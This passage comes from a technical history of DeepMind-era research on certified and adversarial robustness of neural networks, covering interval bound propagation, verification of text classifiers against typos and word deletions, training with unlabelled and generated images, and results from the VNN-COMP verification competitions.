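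| Training | SST, up to 3 typos | AG News, up to 2 typos | SST, up to 3 synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 |
| With random substitutions | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 |
| IBP | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |

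With typos on SST, adversarial training reached 74.9% accuracy under attack, but its true robust accuracy was only 25.8%. For example, the attack failed to break one sentence in which changing "seen" to "sern" turned the prediction from negative to positive. IBP training raised true robust accuracy to 73.1% and lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Synonym substitution permits far fewer versions of a sentence, and there IBP training was only two points more robust than adversarial training and lost three points of clean accuracy.

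Exhaustive search needed up to 1.4 million runs of the network to check a single SST sentence with three typos. IBP needed two runs, and it certified a comparable share of sentences when the network had been trained with IBP. Its bounds were very loose for networks trained in other ways. Huang and colleagues thought this was partly because synonyms can have very different embeddings, which makes the simplex large. Switching to embeddings that place synonyms close together increased the number of examples IBP could verify by up to 33.2%.

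The guarantee also depends on the synonym list. The database listed "loudly" and "aloud" as synonyms, so one counterexample replaced "fails loudly" with "fails aloud", which few people would write.

In the same month, a separate group published *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), which also used IBP. Later researchers criticised the restriction to substitutions. *CERT-ED* (2024) pointed out that inserting a single word voids such a certificate. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) explained that IBP can't handle insertions and deletions in general, because they change the length of the input.

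### Deleting words

The group had found a way around this for deletions in one type of network. *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that respond too little to changes in their input, the opposite of the problem with adversarial examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Given the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy", a network was 86.4% confident that a boy dressed in blue holds a toy. Deleting words from the premise raised its confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test examples in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, at least 78% of the premise could be deleted without lowering the network's confidence.

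Welbl and colleagues required that no deletion, of any combination of premise words, should make the network more confident in its original answer:

P(ŷ|x′) ≤ P(ŷ|x) for every shortened version x′,

where ŷ is the answer for the full text x. They acknowledged exceptions, since deleting a word like "somewhat" can reasonably raise confidence, but considered these very rare in their data.

Welbl and colleagues verified the decomposable attention model, which compares every word in one sentence with every word in the other. Attention gives each word a weight and takes a weighted average of the embeddings. The weights add up to 1, so deleting a word with weight w divides each remaining weight by 1 − w. For example, if three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the last one changes the other weights to 0.625 and 0.375. They could therefore calculate the effect of each single deletion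 exactly, then take the lowest and highest values over all positions. They extended these limits to deletions of several words, partly by using the fact that a weighted average lies within the range of the values it averages. IBP then carried the limits through the remaining layers.

The table gives results for SNLI and a second dataset, MNLI. Each cell shows, in percent, clean accuracy, the share of examples where a beam search found no violation, and the share verified with IBP. The second and third figures count only correct answers. The beam search deleted words one by one and kept the ten most promising versions at each stage.

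| Training | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.22 / 3.36 / 2.83 | 60.00 / 8.77 / 7.77 |
| Discouraging high confidence | 77.32 / 6.28 / 5.82 | 60.74 / 9.47 / 8.83 |
| Adversarial, with beam search | 76.09 / 23.76 / 5.48 | 58.74 / 7.44 / 0.45 |
| IBP | 75.51 / 18.36 to 19.26 (verified to search) | 44.95 / 17.44 to 19.07 (verified to search) |

IBP training verified the most examples on both SNLI and MNLI, but still fewer than one in five. It lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points on SNLI and by 15 points on MNLI, where accuracy fell to 45% on a task with three possible answers.

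A test on short SNLI premises, of up to 12 words or punctuation marks, qualifies IBP's lead, because Welbl and colleagues could try every deletion. The adversarially trained network actually met the specification on 31.90% of examples, compared with 20.68% for the IBP-trained one, but IBP could verify only 5.13% of examples for the adversarially trained network. At least on short texts, adversarial training had produced the better network, but IBP verification could not show this.

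Welbl and colleagues saw the work as a step towards verifying BERT, a leading language model of the time, but named two obstacles. BERT has many more layers, and IBP bounds get looser with each one. BERT also splits words into pieces, so deleting one word can remove several pieces at once.

### When a network defines the allowed changes

Nobody can write a formula for "the same face under different lighting". A change in lighting can alter most pixels by large amounts, but in a coordinated way. A radius around the original image large enough to include the relit face would also include images full of noise.

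A generative model, which learns to produce images from examples, can provide the missing definition. A variational autoencoder, for instance, has two parts. The encoder converts an image into a short list of numbers, its code, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number. The decoder D turns a code z back into an image. If changing the code changes the lighting, a developer can require a classifier f to satisfy

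f(D(z)) = the correct label, for every z with |zᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ ασᵢ for every i,

where α sets how far the code may move. Gowal and others in the group worked on training with such changes in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019). In a disentangled representation, separate parts of the code control separate properties, such as a person's identity and the lighting.

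A proof has to cover the decoder and the classifier as one long network. The decoder was trained only to produce good images, so IBP's bounds may be too loose to be useful by the time they reach the classifier.

In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues tested their semidefinite solver on a decoder alone, using MNIST. The decoder had about 10,000 units. The specification was that the decoded image must stay close to the original image s:

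‖s − D(z)‖² ≤ 40.97 for every z in the box.

The left-hand side adds up the squared differences between pixels, which the semidefinite solver can handle directly, whereas IBP must assume that every pixel takes its worst value at the same time. Of 100 images, the solver verified half at a radius α of about 0.5, while IBP verified half only up to about 0.01. The solver's results closely matched those of a PGD attack up to a radius of about 0.1, so a better proof could have verified few additional images in that range.

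The experiment shows that the solver can handle a decoder of this size, but the guarantee is modest. The limit of 40.97 is the median squared distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label. For half the test images, therefore, an image of a different digit lies within the limit, and the decoder could produce it without violating the guarantee.

A complete learned specification has a similar weakness, because it relies on a generative model that can be wrong in two ways. If the model's training photographs include few people with dark skin, it may render their faces poorly in other light, and a proof would then be weak evidence of how the classifier treats real photographs of them. The model may also change the person along with the lighting, in which case a classifier that correctly detected the difference would fail the specification.

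Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, writing that their method doesn't address problems with data and would be susceptible to biases in a model's training data. Qin and colleagues had met the same difficulty with handwritten digits. They wanted to verify every reasonable input but couldn't define what a reasonable digit looks like, so they verified small neighbourhoods of test images instead. A developer with a generative model could collect real photographs of the same faces in different light and check whether the model can reproduce the photographs. But this would test only a sample, and the proof would be only as reliable as that test.

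## What did adversarial training with extra data achieve?

Members of Kohli's group also worked on training methods without robustness guarantees, because certified training reduced accuracy too much. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the group's IBP network misclassified half of the unaltered images and resisted known attacks less well than an adversarially trained network. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that the guarantees of certified methods did not yet match the empirical robustness of adversarial training. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was an exception. At ε = 0.3, the best earlier accuracy they listed under AutoAttack, 93.96%, came from a certified network, and adversarial training raised the best result only to 96.34%.

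Five DeepMind papers from 2019 to 2021 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 from about 53% to 66%. The largest gains came from additional training images. Kohli co-authored all but the two papers from 2021.

### The objective and robust overfitting

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise adversarial risk, the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image. The standard method, which Aleksander Madry and others developed, substitutes the worst input that PGD finds. For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

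1. Run PGD on each image, typically for about ten steps.
2. Calculate the loss on the altered images.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, treating the altered images as fixed.

Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better on the images they trained on than on new ones. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, noted that Madry's CIFAR-10 network had close to 100% robust accuracy on its training images and 46% on test images.

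Longer training can widen this gap. In robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied in 2020, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Clean accuracy continues to improve on both, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy will miss the problem. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) that the fall begins shortly after the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) drops late in training.

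The usual remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping. The developer regularly attacks the network on a separate validation set and keeps the weights that do best. This limits the loss of robustness but doesn't make the network learn more from its 50,000 training images. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images, the overfitting disappeared.

### A cheaper way to train

On ImageNet, adversarial training needed about 30 PGD steps per batch, which made it very expensive. Using fewer steps can fail badly. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of steps and tested them with MultiTargeted, the group's strong attack. Networks trained with one or two steps had a robust accuracy of 0%, while four steps gave 45.91% and sixteen gave 46.14%. (Gowal and colleagues later got 47.75%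 with two steps. They used early stopping, which may explain the difference.)

The networks with 0% had learned to defeat the weak attack by making the loss jagged around each image, so that its slope pointed nowhere useful. Qin and colleagues measured this as the gap between the actual loss and the loss that the slope predicts:

g(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

Here ℓ(x) is the loss on the original image x, δ is the change to the image, and ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss at x. If the loss on the original image is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.1 for some change, and the actual loss after that change is 0.9, then g is 0.6. The gradient does little to steer PGD towards this point, although the loss there is high. γ, the largest value of g within the radius, measures how far the loss is from linear. It was around 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for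 those trained with four or more.

Since the actual change in the loss is the predicted change plus the error in the prediction,

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

Qin and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep all three terms on the right small. Training still requires a search for the point where the linear prediction is worst, but two gradient steps were enough on ImageNet. If the search found the true γ, the result would be a guarantee, but gradient steps may miss it, so the method is empirical.

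The table shows ImageNet results at 4/255 for a 152-layer network. The second row uses denoising layers, which the group's tests of MultiTargeted had shown to be less robust than they first appeared.

| Training | PGD steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial, with denoising layers | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Local linearisation | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |

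Training took 7 hours on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. The test covered only 1,000 images, but a gap of seven points is too large to be chance. The test did not use MultiTargeted, a stronger attack, because it needs a run for each of 1,000 categories and would have taken days on 50 graphics processors.

On CIFAR-10 the advantage was smaller. Local linearisation reached 52.81% robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack, about level with the best published network's 52.58%. The robust accuracy of local linearisation also depended less on the strength of the attack. On a smaller network, it fell by 2.2 points when MultiTargeted replaced a weaker attack, compared with 5.6 points for adversarial training.

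At a radius of 16/255 on ImageNet, every method scored below 8%. Qin and colleagues saw parts of other objects superimposed on the altered images, and suspected that the radius was too large for the task to make sense.

### Why unlabelled images are enough

Ludwig Schmidt and others had argued in earlier theoretical work that robust classifiers need far more training data than ordinary ones. Labels are expensive because people have to supply them, while unlabelled images cost almost nothing. Uesato and colleagues asked whether the extra images need labels.

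Their argument starts by splitting the errors under attack:

error under attack ≤ ordinary error + share of images whose prediction an attack can change.

Madry's network had an ordinary error of 13% and an error under attack of 54%, so 41 of the 54 percentage points came from unstable predictions. Measuring this instability doesn't require the correct label, so training can reduce it on any image, labelled or not, by making the network give the same answer throughout the attack radius.

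The researchers tried two ways of using unlabelled images in adversarial training. One penalises the difference between the network's current prediction for an image and its prediction for the attacked version. The other first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to guess a label for every unlabelled image, and then runs adversarial training on these pseudo-labels. Combining the two methods gave the best results.

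In a simple statistical model with two overlapping clusters of points in d dimensions, one labelled example can be enough to train an ordinary classifier, but a robust classifier needs a number of labelled examples that grows roughly as √d. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example is also enough for a robust classifier if it is combined with a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d.

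To test this on real images, the researchers hid most of the labels in two datasets. The figures are accuracies under a fairly weak adversarial attack of 20 steps.

| Data | Labelled images only | Plus unlabelled images | Same images, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: 4,000 labelled, 32,000 unlabelled | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 0.01: 1,000 labelled, 60,000 unlabelled | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

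Unlabelled images gave 94% of the improvement that labelled images gave on CIFAR-10, and 91% on SVHN. The paper claims more than 95%, apparently because it divides one accuracy by the other instead of one improvement by the other, but its conclusion still holds with the lower figures.

If stability matters more than labels, wrong pseudo-labels should do little harm. Uesato and colleagues tested this by training the labelling classifier on fewer and fewer images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the classifier's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the network's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of the best network trained without unlabelled images. When they used the same pseudo-labels to train an ordinary classifier, its accuracy fell by almost one point for every additional point of label error.

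They then looked for new images in 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built from automatic web searches and the source of CIFAR-10. They kept pictures from searches that matched the ten categories, removed near-copies of test images, and ranked the rest by an ordinary classifier's confidence. With a 34-layer network, robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack was 52.64% with 100,000 of these images, 53.35% with 200,000 and 48.99% with 500,000. They blamed the drop on irrelevant pictures further down the ranking.

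The networks were now too small to fit even their training data. A 106-layer network trained with 200,000 extra images reached 56.30% robust accuracy, up from 52.58% for the best earlier network. Most of that gain required the greater depth, since the 34-layer network had improved by less than one percentage point.

Yair Carmon and others published nearly the same idea at the same time. Their network had only 28 layers but was trained with 500,000 outside images, and RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 59.53%. Their result with a set that size suggests that careful selection and training matter as much as the number of images.

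### Model size, activation, averaging and data

By 2020, researchers had proposed many improvements to adversarial training, and it was hard to tell which worked. Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 networks, varying one factor at a time. Their baseline network had 28 layers and 36 million weights. They tested every network with a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

Three of the ingredients need explaining. TRADES, a training loss by Hongyang Zhang and others, adds the ordinary loss to a penalty for the largest change in the network's prediction within the radius, so it uses the same split as the work on unlabelled images. SiLU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU, equal to x times the sigmoid of x. Weight averaging keeps a second copy, θ′, of the network's weights, θ, and updates it after every step:

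θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

Training updates θ as usual, and the developer uses the average, θ′, once training ends. With τ = 0.995, about the last 140 steps make up half of that average.

| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 outside images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| SiLU | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| Weight averaging, τ = 0.995 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
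| 46 layers, each twice as wide | 53.24% | 61.14% |

Outside images helped by far the most, adding 7.6 points to the baseline. A larger network added 2.4 points without outside images and 2.7 with them. For similar training time, extra layers helped more than extra width. The other gains were around one point. Differences of a few tenths mean little, because repeated runs of the baseline varied by about 0.2 points and the other figures come from the better of two runs.

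The quality of the outside images also mattered. When Gowal and colleagues repeated Carmon's selection process with a different classifier, robust accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.8 points, but a further increase to one million lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Filling 70% of each batch with outside images instead of half added another percentage point.

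The final network combined these ingredients and had 70 layers and 267 million weights. Without outside images, its accuracy was 57.20% under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 53.74%, and 85.29% on clean images. With outside images, its accuracy was 65.88% under AutoAttack, up from 59.53%, and 91.10% on clean images. About half of the 6.35-point gain with outside images came from the network's size, since a network no larger than Carmon's reached 62.80% with the new recipe.

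Three popular automatic methods for altering training images lowered robust accuracy, although all three had been successful in ordinary training. Rice and others had also found no benefit from such methods, and for a while researchers thought this was peculiar to adversarial training.

### Mixing training images

Rebuffi and colleagues found that altered training images do help when the developer also averages the weights. They compared several techniques:

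- Pad and crop, the usual method, shifts the picture by a few pixels.
- Cutout blanks out a patch.
- CutMix replaces a patch with part of another image.
- MixUp blends two whole images.

Without weight averaging, none of Cutout, CutMix and MixUp beat the best robust accuracy that pad and crop reached during training, which agreed with the earlier studies. After that peak, robust accuracy fell with pad and crop and with Cutout, but held steady with CutMix and MixUp.

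Weight averaging combines the network's weights from many moments in training. If later versions of the network are getting worse, they make the average worse, but if they stay equally good and make mistakes on different images, the average can be better than any of them. Rebuffi and colleagues reported evidence that successive versions had the same total accuracy but made different individual predictions.

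With weight averaging, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a 28-layer network by 3.06 points over pad and crop, while MixUp raised it by 0.91. MixUp prevents overfitting but makes the task harder to learn, so the versions of the network being averaged are weaker. The best network reached 60.07% robust accuracy without any outside images.

### Images from a generative model

In 2020 the gap between training with and without outside images was still almost nine points. The outside images also became unavailable, because the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it over offensive content. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced them with artificial images in three steps:

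1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Draw a large number of new images from the generative model and label them with the classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images.

Generated images help, even though the generative model was trained only on the training set, because adversarial training does not use everything that set contains. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images labels about 96% of new ones correctly, compared with roughly 85% for a robust one. With generated images, the robust network can learn the ordinary classifier's labels at many more points, and it must keep its predictions stable around each of them instead of around the same 50,000 training images.

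Gowal and colleagues worked out two idealised conditions under which training a network of limited size on generated images alone would be as good as training it on unlimited real ones. The conditions are that the classifier supplying the labels is right on every realistic image, and that the generative model produces each image as often as it occurs in the real world.

For a network of unlimited size, the second condition can be much weaker. The generative model only needs some chance of producing every realistic image, no matter what else it produces. But it must not produce adversarial examples for the labelling classifier. If it generated an image almost identical to a real picture of a cat, and the classifier labelled it a dog, the robust network would learn the wrong label for an image very close to the real one.

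No real system meets these conditions exactly but, surprisingly, they imply that even very poor images might help if they are varied enough. Gowal and colleagues tested this without a neural generative model. For each category, they calculated the average and the correlations of the pixel values across its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 random images with the same statistics. These images were coloured blurs, but replacing 20% of each batch with them raised the robust accuracy of a 28-layer network by 0.93 points, about as much as TRADES or weight averaging.

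Robust accuracy still improved when blurry images made up to half of each batch, but larger shares lowered it. This fits the theory, since a network of limited size that uses most of its capacity on blurry images has less left for real ones.

For the main experiments, they compared four neural generative models. Images from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, had visual features closest to those of the test images. With these images, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.88% that the 2020 network had achieved with real outside images. An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, March 2021), had reached 64.20%. It also covered the image-mixing experiments and was later split into two papers.

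### Robust accuracy since 2019

Other groups continued to use generated images after 2021. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of RobustBench results, gives 70.7% for a network by Wang and others and 71.1% for one by Peng and others, both from 2023. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

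The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 do not count as outside images. The figures for Qin and Uesato come from MultiTargeted, and the rest from AutoAttack, alone or combined with MultiTargeted.

| Year | Work | Without outside images | With outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | – |
| 2019 | Uesato and colleagues | – | 56.30% |
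| 2019 | Carmon and others | – | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 57.20% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues, mixed images | 60.07% | – |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues, generated images | 66.10% | – |
| 2023 | Wang and others | 70.7% | – |
| 2023 | Peng and others | 71.1% | – |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 74% | – |

Robust accuracy without outside images rose by nine points between 2020 and 2021, then by eight over the next three years.

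Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to estimate how much this approach could improve robustness. These formulas predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. According to the formulas, robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, however much computing power a developer uses.

They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of these images no longer matched their labels, which undermines an assumption behind adversarial risk, that a change within ε leaves the correct answer the same. At 8/255 the assumption seems to fail for roughly one CIFAR-10 image in ten, so the network is about 16 points below human accuracy, rather than the 26 it would be if people scored 100%. The human study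 was small, so the estimate is rough.

### Other kinds of change, and the missing proof

All of these figures concern one kind of change, in which no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. They don't measure how well a network handles a rotated object, a blurred lens or a larger change to a few pixels. Gowal and colleagues trained separate networks in 2020 for changes measured by straight-line distance, and the best reached 80.53% robust accuracy at a radius of 128/255. Success on small pictures in ten categories also doesn't automatically carry over to harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the same 2020 recipe reached 36.88% robust accuracy with outside images.

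The figures also depend on the attack. One large network in the 2020 study had 71.08% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 60.63% under the full set of attacks. RobustBench's maintainers say they focus mostly on empirical robustness, although they also accept verifiably robust networks.

The group could not have produced the missing robustness proofs with its own verifiers. The most robust network it trained in 2020 had 267 million weights, while the largest classifier in its semidefinite verification experiments that year had 2 million.

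## How far have guarantees scaled?

A guarantee can scale not only in network size but also in input size, perturbation radius and the richness of its specification, which may concern a fixed label or a property such as energy or meaning. DeepMind's main results scaled well in one or two of these respects and remained small in the others.

| Result | Network | Input | Allowed change | Specification | Cases proved |
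|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP on CIFAR-10, 2018 | 17 million weights, 230,000 units | 3,072 pixel values | 8/255 | Label stays correct | 32.0% |
| IBP on ImageNet, 2018 | 8 million weights, 1.8 million units | 12,288 pixel values | 1/255 | Label stays correct | 6.1% |
| Semidefinite solver on CIFAR-10, 2020 | 2 million weights, 20,000 units | 3,072 pixel values | 2/255 | Label stays correct | 46.0% |
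| Pendulum, 2019 | 120 weights | 3 numbers | 0.06 | Predicted energy never rises | 64.2% |
| Word deletion, 2020 | Small attention model | A pair of sentences | Any number of words in one sentence | Confidence never rises | 18.4% |

Weight counts can be a misleading measure of scale, because the number of hidden units matters more for verification. Nearly all of the CIFAR-10 network's 17 million weights are in one layer that connects 32,768 values to 512 units. Gowal and colleagues' ImageNet network had fewer weights but many more hidden units.

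### Certified training after 2018

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues, including Gowal and Stanforth from DeepMind, published CROWN-IBP, a successor to IBP. It first runs IBP forwards to get limits for every hidden unit, then uses those limits in a single backward pass with CROWN. Plain CROWN also needs backward passes for the hidden layers, which makes it too slow for training. CROWN-IBP reached 33.1% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of each wrong category's score, which makes the method practical for datasets with hundreds of categories.

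IBP and CROWN-IBP both minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. The more successful recent methods train on an estimate that may be too low, and leave the proof to a slow, complete verifier that checks the finished network. *CTBENCH* compares the main methods of this kind:

- SABR runs PGD to find a bad point, then applies IBP to a small box around that point, with radius λε. If λ is ¼, the first layer's intervals are a quarter as wide as in ordinary IBP.
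- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP mixes the two losses, L = (1 − τ)L_PGD + τL_IBP. With τ at 0.1, a PGD loss of 0.8 and an IBP loss of 3 give a total of 1.02.

Earlier studies had often copied competing papers' results, which came from different verifiers and less careful tuning. *CTBENCH* used the same seven-layer network throughout and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The last two rows below show results for newer networks, taken from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each cell shows clean accuracy, then verified accuracy, in percent.

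| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, DeepMind, 2018 | 70.2 / 50.0 | 49.5 / 32.0 | – |
| IBP, retuned | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
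| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| 2026, seven layers | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |
| 2026, wider version | 85.4 / 60.3 | 57.7 / 34.6 | 41.9 / 28.4 |

At a radius of 2/255, verified accuracy has risen by 16 points since 2018 and clean accuracy by 13. At 8/255, verified accuracy has risen by only 3.5 points, and most of that gain came by 2021. Since then, the main improvement at 8/255 has been in clean accuracy.

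Tuning also accounts for part of the reported progress of newer methods. At 2/255, MTL-IBP led IBP by 10.4 points in published figures and by 8.4 when both were tuned equally. At 8/255, the lead fell from 0.5 points to 0.1.

At a perturbation size of 8/255, attacks left the MTL-IBP network with 36.0% accuracy and the verifier proved 35.4%, so better proofs could add at most 0.6 points. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 35.9% under attack but classified 78.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 54.3% for the MTL-IBP network. On this design, certified training has therefore caught up with basic adversarial training in accuracy under attack, but not in clean accuracy. It has not matched the roughly 74% under attack that the best adversarially trained networks reach with far more weights and generated images.

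For ImageNet, a direct comparison with 2018 is difficult because DeepMind's network had to choose among 1,000 categories, while TinyImageNet has images of the same size but only 200 categories. The loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training is easier to compare. In 2018, IBP training reduced the number of correct answers by more than two-thirds. The seven-layer network of 2026 classifies 41.2% of unaltered TinyImageNet images correctly, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training in *CTBENCH*, a loss of about one-seventh.

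### Why the loosest bound often trains best

Training with tighter bounds often doesn't produce better networks, even though tighter bounds measure the worst case more accurately. Interval boxes are the least precise relaxation in use, but they remain the most effective basis for training. Nikola Jovanović and others called this the paradox of certified training, and in 2022 they traced it to two properties of the tighter bounds.

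Bounds such as CROWN's can jump during training. When the input z of a ReLU y = max(0, z) could be positive or negative, CROWN bounds the output from below with the line y ≥ z if z can go further above zero than below it, and with y ≥ 0 otherwise. Suppose z lies between −1 and 0.99. CROWN uses y ≥ 0, so the output's lower limit is 0. If a training step raises z's upper limit to 1.01, CROWN switches to y ≥ z and the output's lower limit drops to −1. The loss jumps although the network has barely changed, and the gradient before the step did not reflect this jump. IBP's lower limit is 0 in both cases.

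The other is sensitivity. The sloping side of a ReLU's triangle has slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits on its input. These slopes depend on the weights of earlier layers and are multiplied together across the network, so the gradient is reliable only for very small steps.

The paradox does not always hold. In *CTBENCH*, the tighter CROWN-IBP did worse than IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, but better at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. A plausible reason is that a small radius leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, so the bound has fewer discontinuities.

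### What interval analysis can never certify

Training can remove many of the errors IBP makes by ignoring how units depend on each other, but Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that some remain in every network. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that IBP cannot prove. They found a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points 2 apart, with the number of points proportional to 1/α, that IBP cannot certify for any such network, even though the regions around the points don't overlap and a robust classifier is possible.

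The same three researchers had earlier proved a more encouraging theorem, that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it and has IBP bounds as close to exact as desired. The two results are compatible because a suitable network exists for any given specification with some slack, but no single network suits every specification. The earlier theorem doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that training can find it.

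Replacing the boxes with triangles helps, but Baader and others proved in 2024 that even triangles cannot be exact for some simple functions of several inputs, no matter which ReLU network computes them.

### What the verification competition tests

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP. The organisers run each tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores nothing. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. This selection shows the range of tasks:

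| Task | Weights | Inputs that matter | Specification | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | The controlled drone remains stable | 80 |
| Screening sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box gets the same label | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice given | 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays correct at 1/255 | 200 |
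| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Label stays correct | 200 |
| Generating images of a car ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | The car appears at about the requested distance | 21 |
| VGG-16, full-size ImageNet | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Label stays correct | 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the ones Katz and colleagues verified in 2017. Some of the original checks ran for days without finishing, and the competition now allows 116 seconds per check.

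VGG-16 has eight times as many weights as DeepMind's CIFAR-10 network, but some of its 18 instances allow only one pixel to change. The image generators are also large, but they have five inputs: the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Verifiers can often handle networks with so few inputs by dividing the input range into small pieces, which is infeasible with thousands of pixels.

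*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, in second place, settled 2,437. The same 16 benchmarks contained 2,709 instances in 2026, so the winner settled about 95% if their sizes had barely changed. That rate is little evidence about networks in general, because two in five of those instances used the tiny sentence classifiers, and benchmark proposers set the time limits and often remove the easiest cases.

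α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

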